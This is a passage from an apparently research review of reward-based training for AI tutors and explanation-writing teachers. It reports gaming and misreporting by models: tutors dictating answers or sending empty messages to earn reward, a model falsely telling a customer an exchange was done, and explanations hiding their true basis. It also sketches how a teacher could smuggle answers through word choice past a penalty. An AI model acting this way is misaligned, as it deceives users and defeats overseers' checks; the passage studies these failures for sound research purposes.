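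Even though the tutor's words were hidden, some tutors during development told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in text the student could still see. Others sent messages with no content and were rewarded for whatever the student gained by itself. The correctness check now also rejects dictated answers and conversations in which the tutor never engages with the problem.

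### Why the new test does not stop tutors from telling

The answer to the old problem is of little use on the new one, so the two checks might be unnecessary. Macina and colleagues tested this by leaving out one part of the method at a time with a 4-billion-parameter tutor. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model scored the tutor's next message higher than the one a human teacher had written, in recorded conversations from the MathDial dataset.

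| Training | Gain on new variants | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| With the original problem as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The tutor without the checks gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, about twice as often as the tutor with them, and its students gained about as much. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.04 around each gain, so the four gains are indistinguishable. The 13% in the third row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't reveal the solution. These messages were empty because the tutor used up its token limit while thinking.

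Macina and colleagues' explanation is that the student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out a solution or copies one. If the tutor demonstrates the factorisation and the student copies it out, the tutor's message is removed before the test but the student's copy remains. That copy helps the student solve the variant as much as a factorisation it had found itself. Reinforcement learning suppresses a behaviour only if it scores lower than the alternatives. Telling no longer scores higher than asking, but it doesn't score lower either, so training doesn't reduce a tutor's existing tendency to tell.

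EDUARDO hides the tutor's words partly because people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. The analogy with people is limited here, because a frozen model can use a copied line in its context as easily as one it derived. The test alone therefore cannot reproduce this advantage.

Much of the gain may not come from teaching. The untrained 4-billion-parameter tutor sent empty messages 70% of the time, yet its students gained 0.10. Students of two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations gained 0.13 and 0.14. Gains were 0.21 to 0.24 with the strongest untrained models and 0.29 with the best EDUARDO tutor, which has 27 billion parameters. Macina and colleagues therefore call the gain a weak way to rank tutors and base their claims on outside benchmarks.

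Gains of this size still look better than the absence of transfer that Teo and colleagues found. The variants probably explain part of the difference, since EDUARDO's keep the same steps as the original problem, while Teo and colleagues' share only a skill with it. EDUARDO's student also had a whole conversation instead of one interruption. But about half of the benefit was specific to the original problem. With the untrained 27-billion-parameter model as tutor, the student gained 0.44 when it retook the tutored problem and 0.22 on the variant, with the tutor's words hidden both times.

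Leakage rates depend heavily on the definition of a leak. The same untrained Qwen model leaked in 29.3% of conversations in the TutorRL experiments and 93% in the EDUARDO experiments. By EDUARDO's newer measure, the TutorRL tutor leaked in 83% of conversations. The prompts and judges also differed, but a rule that counts naming the method as a leak will catch far more conversations than one that allows gradual explanations.

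### What the tutors gained and lost

EDUARDO used the same settings for tutors of four sizes. The table shows how often the scoring model scored the tutors' messages higher than a human teacher's, on MathDial and on conversations from Eedi, an online learning platform.

| Tutor size | MathDial, before training | MathDial, after | Eedi, before training | Eedi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 78.0% | 38.7% | 72.4% |
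| 9 billion | 38.0% | 82.2% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| 14 billion | 70.2% | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| 27 billion | 82.4% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% |

The largest tutor scored higher on MathDial than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 74.6%. But only the two smallest tutors improved much, and some of that improvement may come from learning to finish thinking before the token limit. The 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed, and the largest one got slightly worse on Eedi.

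A good prompt can achieve much of what the training did. On TutorMoments, a benchmark of simulated conversations based on real ones, the trained 27-billion-parameter tutor scored 0.96 out of 1 for scaffolding (support that leaves the work to the student) with a plain prompt, and the untrained model scored 0.60. When the prompt included the benchmark's criteria, the trained model scored 0.98 and the untrained model scored 0.90. Training had a clearer advantage in speed, because with the plain prompt the trained tutor used roughly 155 tokens of private thinking per turn and the untrained model used about 970.

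The tutor's mix of teaching moves changed in ways that follow from the reward. Explanations fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%; the checks penalise both. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the reward does not explicitly include them. These requests make the student write out its reasoning, which is the only text it can use in the test.

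Meanwhile, the tutor stopped giving the student work to do alone. Human teachers use such work to withdraw their support gradually as a student improves, which is called support fading. This helps over several problems, but each training conversation covers one problem and ends with an immediate test, so a turn of independent work only uses up time. A reward for progress over a series of problems might preserve this skill. Some encouraging evidence comes from a five-month trial in high schools, described in the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning chose each student's next practice problem, and these students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence.

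### Students that accept only certain kinds of help

Like TutorRL, *Sherpa* retests the student on the original problem with the tutor's messages in context, but it filters those messages first. A language model blocks any message that contains the final answer or doesn't suit the student's assigned preference. When a message is blocked, the tutor receives a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan, and the student's context doesn't change. The tutor's reward is the rise in the student's accuracy, estimated from eight attempts with the conversation and eight without it.

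The tutor has to infer each student's preference from its replies. The six possible preferences are for feedback on the latest attempt, the reason why a step is valid, a division into subgoals, a demonstration of one step, an independent check of a result, or a comparison of two alternatives. The tutor, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained with students that each had one of three of these preferences and with students that had none. The tests covered all six preferences and students with none. Each student was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, which solved 36% of the test problems unaided.

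The table includes a version of TutorRL that *Sherpa*'s developers trained on the same tutor model. The benchmark score in the last column is how often a scoring model preferred the tutor's replies to those of human teachers.

| Tutor's training | Accuracy of students without preferences | Average accuracy, all seven kinds | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 48.6% | 52.5% |
| TutorRL | 63.0% | 52.7% | 63.2% |
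| Students without preferences | 63.1% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Students that want subgoals | 78.7% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Four kinds of student | 76.2% | 69.0% | 79.2% |

Training the tutor with four kinds of student raised the students' average accuracy from 48.6% to 69.0%. With two more training runs included, the mean was 68.9%. When the tutor trained only with students that had no preferences, average accuracy reached just 52.0%.

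Judging by the table, much of the gain seems to have come from the filters making the tutors' explanations more useful to everyone, rather than from the tutors learning to adapt to each student. A tutor trained only with students that want subgoals had no variety of preferences to adapt to, and it did almost as well, at 68.2%. Both tutors also helped students without any preferences far more than the tutor trained with such students did. Variety in training mattered more for the benchmark and for preferences not seen in training, where average accuracy was 65.1% with four kinds of student and 59.9% with subgoals alone.

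Adding a penalty for blocked messages did not help in *Sherpa*. A penalty of 0.25 left student accuracy unchanged but lowered the benchmark score to 70.6%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowered accuracy to 57.5% and the benchmark score to 66.0%. EDUARDO did need a penalty to discourage the tutor from giving away the solution. This is probably because a blocked message in *Sherpa* already uses up one of the tutor's ten turns, whereas in EDUARDO the solution reaches the student and the tutor loses nothing unless a check penalizes it.

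The answer filter is also much narrower than EDUARDO's check. It blocks the final answer but lets the tutor work through every step before it. The student then retries the same problem with those steps in view, so some of the rise to 69.0% may come from students completing a nearly finished solution. Students were not tested on new problems, so this effect can't be separated from learning a method.

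### Scripted preferences and real learners

*Sherpa* had to script the preferences through filters because the student models had none of their own. When it instead described a preference in the student's prompt, students improved about as much from unsuitable help as from suitable help. They often included the required complaint but kept solving the problem, and gave the complaint alone in only 28.9% of the cases that called for it. Three student models from different families also showed much the same pattern of responses to the six kinds of help.

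Real learners differ from the simulated student. An explanation they didn't ask for can still help or confuse them, whereas a blocked message has no effect on the simulated student. Their preferences can change during a conversation and may not match what they need. They seldom say what is wrong with the help they receive. In the Eedi conversations that Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, middle school students wrote about four words per message.

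Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated messages with what real students wrote at the same point. With a prompt adapted from TutorRL, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of move as the student, such as answering or asking for information, half of the time. When the student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2.2% of the time, and overall it was correct too often. Small models trained on real conversations matched the kind of move about two-thirds of the time but reproduced only 5% to 8% of the mistakes. Predicting a student's exact mistake is very hard, so these low figures do not prove that simulated students are useless for training. EDUARDO's student is a Llama model that makes its own mistakes instead of acting out a role, and a tutor that learns to correct those mistakes may be less prepared for a child's misconceptions.

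For the human evaluation of *Sherpa*, its developers recruited 96 high school teachers, rather than using simulated judges, to compare single replies from the trained and untrained tutors. The teachers preferred the trained tutor in 728 comparisons and the untrained one in 187, with 45 ties, so the trained tutor won 75.8% of all comparisons, or 79.6% excluding ties. Each conversation ended with an explicit request for a certain kind of help, which a language model had added to a real student's message. The result is good evidence that experienced teachers think the trained tutor responds better to such requests. The evaluation did not measure whether a student would learn more, and a tutor in a real classroom would rarely get such clear instructions.

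*StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated student on records of real students and used it to reward a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a wrong move that a real student had made, the frozen simulator chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better the chess engine Stockfish rated the new move than the original. Experts rated this tutor above one with only supervised training and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

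Few studies of tutoring with language models measure learning directly. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues examined, 10 measured learning in people, and only one of those tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Several controlled studies found that such tutors improved learning when their help was well structured or adapted to the learner. In another, a conversational tutor called Ruffle&Riley engaged students more than reading did, but they learned no more in the short term.

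## What the student's score fails to detect

Penalties for copying and padding stop a teacher from earning its reward in the easiest ways, but a high score can still come from text that is false, suits only one student, or helps only while the student is reading it. Experiments have clearly shown that text that helps a student while it is reading may not be good for training it, though they used hints instead of Sakana AI's explanations. The evidence for the other two problems is weaker, and some of it is only an argument that they could occur.

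### Hints that help without teaching

Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured both effects for the same hints. They trained models by on-policy self-distillation, with a hint in the teacher's prompt. Before training, they also put each hint in the model's own prompt and recorded how much the model's success rate rose, which they call the hint's utility. Utility resembles a reward based on how well a student performs with the teacher's text in view.

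One test environment was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean dish sponge on a shelf. The hints came from successful attempts by a stronger model. Some listed only its actions, while others added its reasoning, the environment's responses, or both. For a 4-billion-parameter model that completed 10.4% of the test tasks before training, the two measures ranked these hints in exactly opposite orders.

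| Contents of the hint | Rise in success with the hint in view | Success after training, without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 57.9 points | 71.7% |
| Actions and reasoning | 54.5 points | 84.0% |
| Actions and replies | 47.0 points | 86.9% |
| Actions, replies and reasoning | 39.5 points | 87.9% |

Three models and two sources of hints gave six such comparisons. Action lists had the highest utility in five and produced the worst training results in all six. Hints with low utility could also produce poor training results. Checklists raised the same model's success rate by only 31.2 points while it could read them, and training with them brought the rate to just 52.3%.

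Models that could read an action list mostly followed it, and 71–89% of their actions appeared in it word for word. The trained model never sees the list, so it cannot benefit from copying it. The longer hints had lower utility partly because they ended with the action that completed the task, and in 52–97% of attempts the model copied that action first. For example, it would try to put a pepper shaker on the countertop before picking it up, and the environment would return "Nothing happens".

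In a customer service simulation, one model used its hint to skip the task. It told a customer that an exchange had gone through, citing the order number and refund from the hint, but it had not made the exchange. When the hint included the stronger model's reasoning, the model took no action on the database in 33% of its conversations, compared with 0.7% when the hint left the reasoning out.

Utility did predict training results in AppWorld, where models write code to operate simulated apps. Its rank correlation with performance after training was between 0.81 and 0.96 for the three models, compared with 0.46, −0.10 and −0.56 in ALFWorld. A score taken while the student is reading can therefore predict training results well on one task and mislead on another, depending on the shortcuts the task allows.

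The clearest demonstration is a version of ALFWorld in which finishing the task reveals a key, and only the submitted key counts. When the model could read a hint containing just the correct key, it succeeded 98.1% of the time, but training with this hint achieved nothing. Zou and colleagues also tested hints that included the full sequence of steps. Replacing the correct key in these hints with a wrong one lowered utility by 25 points but barely changed the training result. Keeping the correct key but taking the steps from a different task nearly halved the training result, to 45.0%.

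This experiment overstates how serious the problem would be in mathematics, where a student can derive the answer from the question. The hints were also fixed, and the model did not train on their text, whereas Sakana AI's students learn to imitate the explanations. But a hint writer rewarded for utility would learn to supply the key, because no other hint could do much better than 98.1%.

### Measuring whether a hint corrects mistakes

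Zou and colleagues propose a measure based on the student's mistakes instead of its success with the hint. A strong model marks the steps where the student's failed attempts went wrong. For each marked step, the researchers compute how much the hint lowers the log-probability of what the student wrote, then subtract the average drop at the same step across the student's attempts at that task. If the hint lowers the log-probability by 0.5 per token at a mistake and by 0.3 on average at that step, the difference is 0.2.

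This difference correlated positively with training results in all nine combinations of model and environment, though the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. Zou and colleagues also used it to choose hints from a model's own successful attempts. These hints beat randomly chosen ones by 5.1 points early in training, but the lead disappeared by the end of the third pass over the data. A developer could apply the same test to explanations by placing each before a failed attempt and checking whether the mistaken step becomes less probable.

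When used as hints, the model's own failed attempts changed its predictions a great deal but were poor material for training, so measuring the size of the change was not enough. In experiments with software agents, Penaloza and colleagues found that when the student learned from text the teacher wrote, hints that moved the teacher further from the student generally led to worse results. When the student learned from its own attempts, the amount of information in the hint mattered more. This supports a plausibility penalty for text that students will imitate, but not for every kind of hint.

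### What the measurements of leakage count

Penaloza and colleagues also measured leakage by searching the model's messages for ten words and phrases, such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". The share of attempts containing at least one of these terms rose during training for all three kinds of hint. A penalty of 0.1 per occurrence reduced this share, but not substantially, and made no noticeable difference to task performance. Without hints, the student did not use the terms more often as training continued.

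These figures measure how often the model refers to its hint, not how often it copies an answer from one. The search would not flag a model that just repeats an order number from the hint. One of the recorded attempts includes the reminder "Avoid mentioning hints", which contains a listed word but reveals nothing from the hint. The stable rate without hints is therefore weak evidence that the student learned no shortcuts.

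*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether a teacher's feedback revealed confidential information that made the task trivial for the student. It found leaks in at most 5% of responses, and the fewest when the teacher had no access to the answer. This definition of a leak is much broader than a list of words, but it would still miss a hint that removes most of the difficulty without making the task trivial.

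Leakage can also affect the student's weights. According to *DemoPSD*, other researchers have proved that a student cannot fully match a teacher that sees hidden information, however large the student is. Suppose a teacher that sees the solutions writes "4" on half of the problems and "5" on the other half, and the student cannot tell the two kinds apart. The student's best prediction gives each number a probability of 0.5, which leaves a divergence of 0.69 from the teacher. More training can close this gap only if the student memorises which answer belongs to which question. *DemoPSD* describes performance in self-distillation as improving quickly, peaking early and then gradually declining.

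### Doubts that an informed teacher leaves out

A teacher that knows the answer may also stop showing how to search for one. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on self-distillation in mathematics. It reports that a model shown the solution gives lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to reconsider less often. In one study, the accuracy of reasoning models fell by up to 17% in relative terms, although the same information helped models that did not produce long reasoning.

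Average accuracy can hide part of the damage. In another study in the review, self-distillation raised a model's success on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, because the model lost some of its less common ways of reaching the answer.

Sakana AI's solution score has no term for hesitation, and the plausibility penalty is a weak safeguard because it penalizes omissions less than unexpected additions. If the student would write "wait" with a probability of 0.3 and the teacher never does, the divergence at that position is only about 0.36, provided that the relative probabilities of the other words stay the same. If the teacher is certain to write a word that the student gives a probability of 0.01, the divergence is 4.6.

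Sakana AI's teacher shows no obvious sign of this problem, since its explanations are longer than DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and include additional checks. But Cetin and colleagues scored each student on one answer per problem, so one cannot tell from their results whether the students' range of approaches narrowed. Sampling 16 answers per problem would be a simple way to check.

Robert and Qader suggest a criterion from robotics, under which privileged information is safe to show a teacher if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see when tested. In one experiment, a driving agent that knew the exact layout of a scene successfully taught an agent that had only a camera, because the camera image showed much of the same layout. A bare final answer fails this criterion if the student cannot yet solve the problem, but a plan or a correction is easier to reconstruct.

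The few direct comparisons partly support this criterion. In one, students of a stronger teacher scored 63.0 on a Chinese examination benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints without the calculations. In another, correcting only the faulty steps of a student's attempt worked 5.27 points better than giving the teacher the reference solution. Neither study trained a teacher to write explanations, but both suggest giving the teacher something other than the complete solution.

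### A teacher that fits one student

Training can teach the teacher to exploit quirks of the frozen student. A phrase might make the solution more probable for this student because similar phrases preceded correct answers in its training data. The teacher would then use the phrase more often, whether or not it helped other models or people.

Cetin and colleagues' results with a second scoring student and with larger trained students make it less likely that the teacher's explanations work only for one particular student. But all of these students were Qwen models, which may share the same tendencies.

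Robert and Qader give a reason to test on other model families. In some reinforcement learning experiments, even random rewards improved the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models. Sakana AI's main students learned by imitation, so this effect may not apply to them, but the result shows that a method can appear to work because of the model family used to test it.

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* provides the best evidence that training with one student's reward can help a different student. Its trained rewriter helped a Llama student even when a Qwen student determined the reward. But the rewriter edited existing reasoning, so it had less freedom than a teacher that writes whole explanations.

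To detect overfitting during training, a developer could have a held-out student score the explanations at regular intervals. This student would be a frozen model from another family, and its scores would not affect the reward. If the original student's scores kept rising while the held-out student's levelled off or fell, the teacher would be learning something specific to the original student. The extra scoring would add little computation, since scoring an explanation is much faster than writing one. Different models divide text into different tokens, so the developer should compare how the two students rank explanations of the same problem, not their raw scores.

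Several students could also determine the reward together. Suppose three students give a solution the following average log-probabilities after two invented explanations.

| Explanation | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a phrase that suits student 1 | −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.55 | −0.40 |
| Explains the step in ordinary terms | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

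Training on Student 1's score alone would reinforce the phrase, but the average score is higher for the ordinary explanation. The evidence that averaging helps is indirect. *Sherpa*'s tutor coped better with unfamiliar preferences after training with several kinds of simulated student, but these students were all the same model with different filters. Students from one model family may also share a weakness that adding more of them would not expose.

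### Students that copy a teacher's flaws

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies a different failure, in which the student is the model being trained. In what the paper calls teacher hacking, the student learns its teacher's errors, so training brings it closer to the teacher but further from the correct distribution of responses.

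The correct distribution is normally unknown, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a language model to stand in for it. They trained a teacher on that model's responses and a student on the teacher's, then measured the student's distance from both models. Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained on a fixed set of responses, but not when the teacher or the student wrote new ones during training. More varied prompts or a larger fixed set also reduced it.

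Sakana AI's students also make several passes over a fixed set of explanations, but they see only the text, while Tiapkin and colleagues trained their student on the teacher's full probabilities for each token. Nobody has established that teacher hacking affects Sakana AI's students. A developer could reduce the risk by having the teacher write a new explanation of each problem for every pass.

The two failures could also reinforce each other. If the teacher adopts a useless phrase because it raises the frozen student's score, new students will learn to write that phrase. Fresh explanations would not solve this, because the teacher would repeat the phrase in all of them.

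### Whether a private code could develop

In principle, a teacher could even hide the answer in its choice of words. Whenever the student assigns equal probability to two phrases, the teacher could choose between them based on the solution, which conveys one bit. Ten such choices are enough to convey any AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999.

The plausibility penalty would barely discourage this. Each choice has a divergence of 0.69, so ten choices add 6.9. In an explanation of 3,000 tokens, that raises the average divergence by 0.0023 and lowers the reward by about 0.007. The maximum term does not change if another token already has a divergence above 0.69.

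Freezing the student is a much stronger obstacle to a shared code, because the student cannot learn what the teacher's choices mean. The teacher would have to find associations that the student already has, and these probably don't include an arbitrary code. If the teacher and student train together, as in JOLT, both can adapt, so a shared code is more plausible.

*The Balloon Effect* (2026) shows that text can carry information its readers would miss. Student models picked up hidden traits from a teacher's text, including text made up of numbers. Altering the parts of the teacher that produced the visible traces of these traits removed most of those traces, but only about half of what the student learned. Another method reduced the transfer to 6% of its original level, but it required token probabilities from both this teacher and a neutral one, which a filter that only reads the text does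 not have.

That experiment concerns traits passed on through training, not a code that a teacher develops to raise a frozen student's score. The published results for Sakana AI's teacher do not show whether such a code arises, and reading examples would be a poor way to find one. A better test would be to have another model reword the explanations, then score them again with the same student. If the solution's probability fell sharply even though the reasoning was unchanged, that would show that the score depended on the exact wording.

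### Truth, readability and faithfulness

An explanation can also hide nothing and still be wrong. For the earlier problem of finding the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4, a teacher might write that every polynomial has its smallest value at x = 0. The claim is false, but it leads to the correct minimum of 4. This explanation would receive a high solution score if it made the answer probable, and the plausibility penalty would not prevent this if the student often made the same mistake.

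Students may still do well on benchmarks after training on text with many false statements. Li, Cao and colleagues found that students learned almost as well from long reasoning with wrong answers as with correct ones. Finding the false statements requires a separate check of each step, such as the judge that EDUARDO uses to catch tutors' errors. But a judge also makes mistakes, and a teacher trained against it may learn to exploit them.

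Prover-verifier games are an earlier attempt to make a model's solutions easier to check. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues published in 2024, a small model learned to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, while a larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small model would accept. They also trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions, which made the small model better at rejecting errors. As training went on, people working under time pressure checked the correct solutions more accurately.

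Unlike the verifier in prover-verifier games, Sakana AI's student never has to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, because the training code always supplies the reference solution. It also never receives deliberately misleading explanations. The success of prover-verifier games is therefore not evidence that Sakana AI's reward makes explanations readable or trustworthy for people.

An explanation can be correct and clear but still misrepresent how the model found the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) sets up situations that reward this. A model was given algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and was told not to use the solution. A reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge, then selected the highest-scoring of 16 responses. It gave higher scores to correct answers but lower scores to responses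 that disclosed using the book.

Choosing responses by this score raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%. The share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, a difference of fewer than three of the 254 test problems. The advantage from having the solution in the book shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so much of the improvement came from choosing better answers rather than from more cheating.

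A second task provides clearer evidence. The model had to choose a pronoun, without relying on stereotypes, for a sentence that mentioned a profession. Selecting responses by the reward model's score raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the part that depended on the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgements in the explanations rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. In most comparisons, training the model on the reward model's preferences, instead of just selecting responses, widened the gap between what influenced the answers and what the explanations mentioned.

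Like this reward model, a student's log-probabilities are limited because they depend only on the text. Sakana AI's teacher is also unfaithful by design, since it writes as though it did not know the solution. Its explanation can still be useful as training material, but it is not a reliable record of how the teacher found the answer. It is an open question whether students learn from such texts to hide the real basis of their own answers.

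Ferreira and colleagues reduced misleading explanations by running the model again without the forbidden information and giving the reward model both the text and a note of whether the answer had changed. For a teacher that always has the solution, this comparison would mostly confirm what the developer already knows. It would be more useful for checking whether the reasons students give affect their answers.

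Testing whether an explanation is useful to people requires human participants. Asking them which text they prefer, as in the evaluation of *Sherpa*, is not enough, because help may improve performance only on the current problem, as Teo and colleagues found with simulated students. A stronger test would have people study the explanations, then solve new problems without them, and compare their results with those of a group that studied ordinary worked solutions for the same amount of time.
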